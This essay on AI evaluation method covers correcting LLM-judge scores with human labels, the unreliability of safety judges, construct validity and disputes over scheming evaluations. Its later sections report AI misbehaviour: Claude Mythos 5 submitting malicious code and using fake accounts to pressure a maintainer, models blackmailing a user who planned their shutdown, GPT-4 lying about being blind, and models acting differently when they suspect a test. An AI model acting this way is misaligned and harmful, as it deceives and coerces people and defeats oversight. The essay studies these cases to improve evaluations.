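Evaluators should have people label a random sample of the outputs that an LLM judge has scored, estimate the judge's errors from those labels, and correct the result. This is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. For example, if a model fails 1% of the time, a judge that is right 90% of the time will report an uncorrected failure rate of about 11%.

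Evaluators use LLM judges because programs can't mark most open-ended answers, and people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of them. Safety tests often have no answer key, so they rely on judges especially heavily.

### How judges err

Judges can favour an answer because of its position in a pair, its length or its tone, and they can favour their own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises the evidence for each bias. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

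The size of each bias depends on the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on one benchmark and found almost no preference for longer answers, but warned against generalising from that set-up. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text were affected more by length than by order. An evaluator can check for order effects by presenting every pair in both orders, but has to measure the other biases on the task at hand.

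A judge model's favouritism towards its own replies is easy to confuse with general leniency. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models write 3,000 replies in simulated mental-health, companion and coaching conversations, then had each model grade every reply from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. But the published averages imply that it also scored the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher, so only about 0.4 points looks like favouritism. Claude was the strictest judge overall, so the same adjustment would weaken the finding that it didn't favour its own replies.

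### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Suppose a judge decides whether each run was a failure. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-failures it clears. The judge's reported failures are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

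observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease.

If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a model fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, the judge catches 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990 runs. It therefore reports a failure rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%. If it reports 14% for another model, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 5%.

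When failures are common, the same judge underestimates their rate instead. It would report a true failure rate of 90% as 82%, because missed failures would outnumber false alarms.

The formula can't correct the result of a test in which the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because a judge that never flags anything would also report 0%. Once labels show what share of failures the judge catches, the evaluator can use the earlier formula for the smallest rate a test can detect.

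### How many labels the correction needs

Evaluators don't know a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, because they estimate both from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

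Here p is the observed rate in n runs, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The evaluator has m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled non-failures. The denominator shrinks as the judge gets worse, which makes the corrected rate much less certain.

For the model with an observed failure rate of 14% in 1,000 runs, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Human labels | Interval for the true failure rate |
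|---|---|
| None, with both 90% figures treated as exact | 2.3% to 7.7% |
| 100 failures and 100 non-failures | 0% to 12.5% |
| 100 failures and 1,000 non-failures | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| 200 random runs, with the judge ignored | 2.7% to 9.0% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all the runs are non-failures and any of them could be wrongly flagged as a failure. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would put about six in seven on non-failures here.

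The last row shows that 200 random labels can be more useful without the judge than with it. According to Lee and colleagues, with many labels and unlimited judge scores, adding a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise answer than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, the judge never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was good enough to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

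They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected score there is zero, and scores can't be negative, so the interval includes only its upper half. With the same judge and an observed score of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers, which a judge had classified as similar or not. On labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and these error rates, so their intervals included the uncertainty in both. They stated their assumption that the error rates would hold for pairs of human reviewers, which the labelled set did not include.

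### How a judge can create a false difference

Two models can be soundly compared on uncorrected scores only if the judge's errors affect both equally. Suppose each model fails in 5% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of failures from both. Because the models write in different styles, the judge's specificity (the share of successful runs it correctly clears) is 95% for one and 90% for the other. The measured failure rates are then 9.25% and 14%. With 1,000 independent runs per model, this difference would be highly significant in an ordinary test, even though the true failure rates are equal.

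Correcting both scores with the judge's average specificity increases the false difference from 4.75 points to about 5.8, because the formula divides it by 0.825.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger error in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 behind with the other. A shared correction increased those false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

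Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures this with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 means the judge does no better than chance. For one judge, the index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A report that compares models should give this index for each model separately, with a confidence interval.

A shared correction can be unsafe even when the difference in the index is small. On mathematics questions the two models were nearly tied, and the intervals for the difference in the index included zero. Raw scores still put Gemma about 4 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to between 6 and 9 points.

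Lee and colleagues claim as an advantage of their method that labels from one set of outputs can correct scores on another with a different failure rate. They show that this works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but Fiedler shows that these may change when the model being evaluated changes. Evaluators therefore need labels for each model they compare, at least until they have shown that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for those models.

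### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct an average score, and it works for ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts. The evaluator:

1. scores every output with the judge
2. has people label a random subset without seeing the judge's scores
3. calculates how far the judge's average differs from the human average on that subset
4. subtracts this bias from the judge's average on all the outputs
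5. widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the bias.

The simplest version is

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average on labelled outputs)

standard error = √(s_J²/N + s_D²/n)

where N is the number of outputs, n is the number of labelled outputs, s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between human and judge scores.

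Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 3.8 out of 5. On 50 random answers, people give an average of 3.4 and the judge gives 3.7. The judge's scores are 0.3 points too high, so the corrected average is 3.5. If the standard deviation is 0.9 for the judge's scores (s_J) and 0.6 for the differences between the judge's and people's scores (s_D), the 95% interval is about 3.3 to 3.7. The raw judge scores would have given an interval of 3.74 to 3.86, which is narrower but too high.

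A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the human ones. If the judge's scores have no predictive value, the weight falls towards 0 and the result depends on the human labels alone. With enough labels, PPI++ is therefore at least as precise as an estimate that uses only the human labels.

Arawjo expresses the benefit as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

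effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. If ρ² is 0.6, 50 labels among 1,000 outputs are worth about 116. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and discarding its scores if ρ² is below 0.2.

The correlation depends on how common failures are, so a judge that seems accurate may save very little human work when failures are rare. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, ρ² is 0.64 when half the runs fail but only about 0.25 when 5% do. At the 5% rate, 200 labels among 1,000 runs, combined with the judge's scores, are about as informative as 250 labels alone.

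The human labels must come from a random sample of the outputs being evaluated and must be separate from any examples used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels for each model or condition, and the paper recommends 30. The minimum of 15 is a practical cut-off based on simulations and on earlier evidence that the method works poorly with very few labels, and it doesn't guarantee a useful interval.

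When the labels cover a random sample of each model's outputs, the correction doesn't depend on the judge treating different models alike. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the difference right. But a correction can't fully make up for a judge that is close to guessing. PPI++ put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead, about three times the true difference, and three of its four intervals missed the true value.

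### Why high agreement doesn't justify raw scores

Researchers often show that a language model judge agrees with human raters and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with groups of equal quality, where a test at the 5% level should find a false difference 5% of the time. On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement on several standard measures was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

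Agreement measures how closely individual scores match, but a comparison between two groups depends on whether the judge is equally generous to both. The pattern probably arises because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one group shows up as statistically significant. Scoring more outputs makes this worse because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

Arawjo simulated judges with built-in biases and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, false positives became less common as kappa rose, but a kappa of 0.81 could still go with a false-positive rate of about 37%. The rate for a control without bias stayed at 5%. High agreement therefore can't rule out a harmful bias, though the simulations don't show how often real judges have one.

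Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, in which six models from different providers rated 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average rating had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings, which counts as "substantial agreement". A test on the raw scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly.

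Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on average. Prediction-powered inference with the 120 human ratings gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays, and the difference was significant in only 5% of them. Most of the judges were small models, and stronger ones might have been less biased, but a researcher could not have detected these judges' bias from the agreement figure.

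Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, which used artificial data, a new prompt made answers better but shorter, and a judge that favored long answers rated the two prompts equal. After correction, the new prompt scored 1.4 points higher on a 25-point scale, close to the true difference of 1.5.

### Tests of safety judges

Judges can be especially unreliable when scoring safety because their standard for harm may differ from the evaluator's. Three studies from 2026 tested this in different ways.

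**Accuracy under changed conditions.** *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The judged responses came from four open-weight models during attempts to bypass their safeguards, so they differed from the text on which developers normally validate judges. On a set evenly split between harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was in the mid-50s, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied with the model, the type of attempt and the subject.

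These figures describe accuracy only on responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers saved labour by having people label only those. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to mark. It also means the study can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from a different definition of harm.

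The study provides strong evidence of false alarms. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round). False alarms particularly affect tests that collect many responses and count a success if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. When the researchers corrected for false alarms on one model, the method with the highest reported success rate turned out to have the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

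**Disagreement across types of harm.** *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six general-purpose models judge responses to about 350 requests. Some requests concerned violence and other overt harms, and the rest automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. In English, the judges agreed on whether a response was safe 92% of the time for overt harms and 74% for the other group. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.60 for overt harms and about zero for the other group.

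When most responses get the same verdict, 74% agreement between judges can be no better than chance. Two judges who each label a random 85% of responses safe will agree on about 74% of them. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, most judges called nearly all the advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The study had no human labels, so its results measure consistency and can't show which judge was right. But a developer could get a very different safety score by changing the judge.

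**Rigid definitions of harm.** Evaluators usually put a safety policy in the judge's instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges followed such a policy, using prompts labelled by professional annotators. Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy, but this could simply mean that the policy matched what the judges had learned in training.

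The team then changed the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

The judges seemed able to follow the new rules, since they changed more than twice as many verdicts when Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2. Explanations of recent slang and events also improved their performance on prompts they would otherwise have misunderstood. An evaluator with an unusual policy should test the judge on cases where that policy and a typical one give different answers, because high average accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that the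 judge is applying the policy.

### When the human labels are inconsistent

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes and disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that evaluators have already resolved any disagreement. This assumption matters most when failures are rare.

Suppose a model fails in 100 of 2,000 runs, a judge marks every run correctly, and people mislabel 5% of runs at random. They recognise 95 of the failures but also label 95 of the 1,900 good runs as failures. Against these labels, the perfect judge appears to catch only half of the failures, and correcting its scores reproduces the human error, giving a failure rate of 9.5% instead of 5%.

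Random errors do less damage to ratings on a scale, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. Arawjo notes that prediction-powered inference doesn't require perfect raters, and that evaluators can average several people's ratings to improve the labels. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share.

For rare failures, a second person should check every run that the first labelled a failure and a random sample of the others. Checking only the runs where the human and the judge disagree would favour the judge, because it would leave the mistakes they share uncorrected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its authors reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. That is reassuring when nearly a quarter of the responses are harmful, but a 5% error rate would be a serious problem if only 1% were.

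Some disagreement between labellers isn't error, because people may understand a response and still differ about whether it is harmful. More labels can then show how opinion divides, but they can't produce a single correct answer. The evaluator should say whose standard the score represents, such as the majority view of trained labellers applying a particular policy, and report how often those labellers agreed. Arawjo advises against using a language model as a judge if people wouldn't reach substantial agreement, which usually means a kappa above about 0.6.

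Inconsistency among human labelers doesn't justify relying on raw judge scores. A judge's verdicts reflect a standard it learned in training, which the evaluator may not know or want. With human labels, the evaluator can at least choose the standard and measure how consistently people apply it.

### When a panel of judges helps

A panel averages several judges' scores or takes a vote, in the hope that the judges' errors cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

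The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for questions that share a source also applies to judges, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. It was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an average of about 67.5% for all nine. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may come from items on which people were almost evenly split, where the majority label is close to arbitrary. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

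*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of several judges with the best single judge on seven sets of ratings, and the median was not clearly better on any of them. A panel can still be useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best, because finding out requires human labels and a panel will usually beat a judge picked at random.

Averaging is riskier when one judge misses serious failures. In the study by Keeman and Keeman, Gemini flagged failures in 9.7% of replies to people in crisis, and Claude in 30.8%. An average of the two would hide some of the failures that only Claude flagged. The only human reference was one psychologist at a company that makes its own judge, so it is uncertain how many of Claude's flags were right. Instead of averaging, a safety team could send a run to a person if any judge flags it. With two judges whose errors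 are independent, each with 90% sensitivity and specificity, this would catch 99% of failures but wrongly flag 19% of good runs.

Evaluators can treat a panel as a single judge and correct its scores in the same way, whatever rule the panel uses. Averaged scores need checking, because Arawjo's false finding about student essays came from the average of six judges. Unanimous verdicts need checking too, because 29 of the 319 in Kohli's main test were wrong. People can first review the runs on which the judges disagree, but the labels for the correction must still come from a random sample that includes runs on which they all agree.

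## Should method be fixed before asking what a test measures?

Only some problems of method can be fixed before asking what a test measures. Evaluators can repair broken scaffolds, correct answer keys and enlarge samples that are too small without agreeing on what "bias" or "scheming" means. But they need at least a working definition before they choose tasks to sample, decide when elicitation is complete, or label outputs to check a judge.

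### The case for repairing method first

Noise can hide what a test measures. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, but half of the variation in each test's scores is noise. A standard formula from psychology gives the correlation a researcher would see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that isn't noise. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and their true correlation is 1, the observed correlation is only 0.5. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the tests measure different abilities.

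Faulty scoring can have the same effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank models alike. The study first compared some of its rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study. On ten shared benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.74. On four others, where a free-text answer had to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because the two studies' prompts led models to format their answers differently.

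This check was crude because only three models appeared in both studies. But Desai and colleagues were right to drop those four benchmarks, along with four more on which the best model barely beat the median. Otherwise they could have mistaken a formatting problem for a finding about concepts.

Faults of method are also easier to agree on. Two researchers who disagree about whether language models reason can still agree that an answer key is wrong. Researchers can also use statistics to find some of these faults automatically. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a search through thousands of benchmarks that found as many as one in twenty to be invalid.

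Fixing method often takes less work too. A marking program may take a day to fix, whereas psychologists have argued about what intelligence means for over a century. New agentic tasks and trials with people are exceptions. A critic also needs only one fault in method to dismiss a report. For example, a developer accused of releasing a deceptive model can avoid debating what deception is by showing that the judge flags honest answers.

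A flawed score can still be useful evidence. A noisy test can reveal a large difference, and a genuine success proves that the model can do the task. The argument for fixing method first is much stronger when a score is used to claim that a model can do no better.

### The case for settling the concept first

If a test measures the wrong thing, more data only narrows the interval around a misleading number. *BiAxisBias* (2026) argues that construct validity concerns how people interpret a score, not merely whether the score is repeatable. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark whose results people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

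Repairs to method also depend on what a test is meant to measure. To sample tasks, an evaluator has to know what the sample should represent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, notes that the school problems in GSM8K and the much harder ones in FrontierMath are both presented as measuring mathematical ability. A confidence interval for a score on either test applies only to problems like the ones in that test.

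The right way to elicit answers also depends on what the test is meant to measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, models' success rate roughly doubled when they could keep trying with feedback. The higher rate might reflect better elicitation or a different ability, depending on what the evaluator means by answering expert questions. Scoring also depends on definitions. A judge that marks all financial advice as unsafe is accurate under one definition of harm and useless under another, so human labellers need a definition before their labels can calibrate it.

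*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore agrees that researchers should define a concept explicitly before they design or validate a test of it.

### A bias test that rewards careful reading

Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a news report on the Stanford research, explains that a biased model can also pass as unbiased if it is good at spotting trick questions.

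The news report describes BBQ as closer to a test of reading comprehension. Desai and colleagues tested a slightly different idea, that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning. They found that it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new model.

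The finding doesn't show that BBQ fails to measure bias. Bias benchmarks often correlated weakly with each other, so even a modest correlation with reasoning could be stronger than those correlations. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks. The result may therefore reflect the lack of a shared concept of bias as much as it reflects BBQ itself.

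The same uncertainty affects other safety benchmarks. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often ranked models quite differently. Either some of the tests are bad or their creators mean different things by the same word. Desai and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which without precise definitions. This is good evidence for the validity-first view.

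But scoring may explain some of the pattern. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Part of this format effect may come from which benchmarks use which format. If most benchmarks scored by an LLM judge test refusal, then use of a judge is partly a proxy for testing safety rather than ability.

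An evaluator could separate bias from poor reasoning with a control. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues suggest comparing a model's results with a baseline that tests only the confounding skill. For BBQ, this could be a set of questions with missing information but no stereotypes, such as which of two closed boxes is heavier. If a model guesses just as often on those, its mistakes on BBQ are weak evidence of bias. The control is ordinary experimental method, but an evaluator would have little reason to add it without first asking what else BBQ might measure.

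### What a model answers and what an agent does

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence about an agent built on the same model. In the paper's example, a questionnaire tells a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must now choose. A real agent would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions an update in passing.

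The agent's situation differs in four ways:

- Its inputs are longer and messier, and nobody has highlighted the moral issue.
- It can combine many small actions, whereas the questionnaire usually offers a few set options.
- It sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- Its scaffold adds memory, planning and extra reasoning.

Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about ability, such as a model that did far better on questions about dates once it had tools. That shows agents can do more, but not that they behave less safely. They also cite more relevant studies, in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary.

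UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it correctly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a questionnaire would have missed the behaviour.

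Adding more questions would not fix that. Still, a simple check of method can expose some bad questionnaires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a test has to be reliable to be valid, and that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model's answers about its own conduct change in this way, the evaluator can reject the questionnaire without settling what "safety" means. Consistent answers would not be enough to show that the questionnaire is valid.

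### The dispute over scheming evaluations

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. All twelve authors worked at AISI, so this criticism came from inside the field.

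Ape language research had looked very promising. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs asking for an orange, had no grammar. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the field.

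Terrace's success partly supports fixing method first, since nobody found the prompting until he kept complete records. But he was also testing a rival explanation, that Nim signed more or less at random until he got food. Without some idea of how language differs from begging, he could have learned little from the counts.

Summerfield and colleagues made four main complaints about scheming research, and these can be sorted as follows:

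| Complaint | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is often anecdotal. | Method | Count the behaviour over many runs and scenarios. |
| Studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. | Mostly method | Remove the suspected cause and compare, after deciding which harmless explanations to rule out. |
| Nobody has said clearly what would count as evidence of scheming. | Concept | State in advance which behaviour would qualify and which wouldn't. |
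| Researchers exaggerate what their findings mean. | Both | Limit the claim to the situations tested, and justify words such as "intends". |

In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Several researchers replied that the criticism was too broad. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained of "getting lumped in" with weaker work. Greenblatt had led a study that told a model in one condition, but not in another, that refusing harmful requests would lead to retraining. Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition and acknowledged that their complaints didn't apply to every paper. Apollo Research's *More capable models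 are better at in-context scheming* also reports results with and without a strong instruction to pursue a goal, which helps show whether a model is only following that instruction.

Few people disagreed in principle with the complaints about method. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne calls the core recommendations hard to argue with and suspects that people disagree mainly about how common the faults are.

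The argument over contrived scenarios is harder to resolve. In an Anthropic study, models learned from a fictional user's emails that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some of them blackmailed him. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that the team had closed off the harmless options one by one. This is good elicitation for showing that a model will blackmail someone under some conditions, but bad sampling for estimating how often models do so, because the scenarios don't represent ordinary use. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the study claimed before judging whether its method was sound. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger defended the study on these grounds, saying that the team had been very open about the scenario being a stress test.

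Better controls won't settle what to call the behaviour, either. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that "scheming requires intent", so a model that someone has steered into bad behaviour isn't scheming. But deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs, since deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false. A developer can postpone this debate. If a model disables its monitoring in 5% of realistic runs and never in the control condition, the developer has a problem whatever the behaviour is called.

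### When the model recognises the test

Test recognition is the hardest case for the view that method should come first, because a study with flawless methods can still measure only how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

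Suppose, as an invented worst case, that a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate is 0.4%. An evaluator who saw no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs would normally report an upper bound of 0.3%. Counting only the 40 runs in which the model didn't suspect a test raises that bound to about 7%. Lowering it to 0.3% again would take around 25,000 runs, and the runs without suspicion might still be unusual in other ways.

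The 96% figure doesn't show that the problem is this bad, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, and it might be just as suspicious during real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

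A randomised comparison could estimate how much the signs of a test change a model's behaviour. The evaluator would run the same scenarios with and without those signs and compare how often the model misbehaves. With independent runs, distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 3% takes about 760 runs in each condition. The evaluator also has to check that removing the signs made the model less suspicious. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs with them and 94% without, finding no difference in misbehaviour is very weak evidence that suspicion has no effect.

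Other repairs help in some cases:

- Tasks taken from real use are harder to recognise, and they also represent deployment better.
- Fine-tuning helps with hidden abilities but is much less useful for measuring propensities, because training may change the tendency the evaluator wants to measure.
- Monitoring after release provides evidence about real behaviour, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

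Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the later simulations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated is dangerous whatever its motives.

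Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training could have improved, or they may have recognised the evaluation. Repeating the same test can't show which explanation is right, but varying the cues that reveal a test, while using the same model, might.

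### How far the proposed order holds

Which problem to tackle first depends partly on which causes the larger error. If a score is off by b points because the test measures the wrong thing, and its standard error is s points, then

typical error = √(b² + s²)

If b is 3 and s is 10, the typical error is 10.4 points, and using four times as many independent tasks reduces it to 5.8. If b is 10 and s is 3, the same increase in tasks reduces it only from 10.4 to 10.1. Evaluators can calculate s but rarely know b, so they may be tempted to keep reducing s.

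Fixing the method first works best when success on the task is close to what the evaluator cares about. If the question is whether a model can break into a particular kind of server, most of the doubt is about elicitation, sample size and whether the break-in was genuine. For bias, harm or scheming, how evaluators define the concept affects which scenarios, controls and labels they choose, so they have to work on the definition and the method together.

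An evaluator can start without a finished theory by defining the ability or behaviour in question and stating who will use the model and which situations the claim covers. About a fifth of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed didn't define the ability or behaviour they tested. The next step is to fix faults that matter under any definition, such as broken tools and wrong answer keys.

The evaluator can then check validity on a small scale before paying for thousands of runs, for example by adding neutral questions to a bias test or putting an agent in the situation that a questionnaire only describes. These checks will often show that the definition needs to change. Statistical tools such as Ai2's *BenchMIRT* can also help, by auditing benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. But as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* argues, no purely statistical procedure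 can establish that a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure. That also takes knowledge of the subject and a theory of the concept.

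## What makes a result stand up to a hostile reviewer?

A hostile reviewer is competent and has a motive to reject a result. A result can withstand such a reviewer only if the evaluator set the rules before seeing any results and kept records that let the reviewer check each step.

### Who attacks a result, and how

A developer contesting a finding that its model is dangerous will usually argue that the successes weren't genuine. It may look for leaked answers, help from the testers or a judge that flags harmless output. It may also argue that no real user could match the evaluator's elicitation.

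A critic who disputes a finding of safety looks for successes that the evaluator missed. A developer can rerun its own model, but critics often have only the published report, so they attack whatever it leaves out.

A regulator must apply the same standard to every company, and will ask whether the evaluator followed the required procedure and whether the result resolves the question in the rule. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

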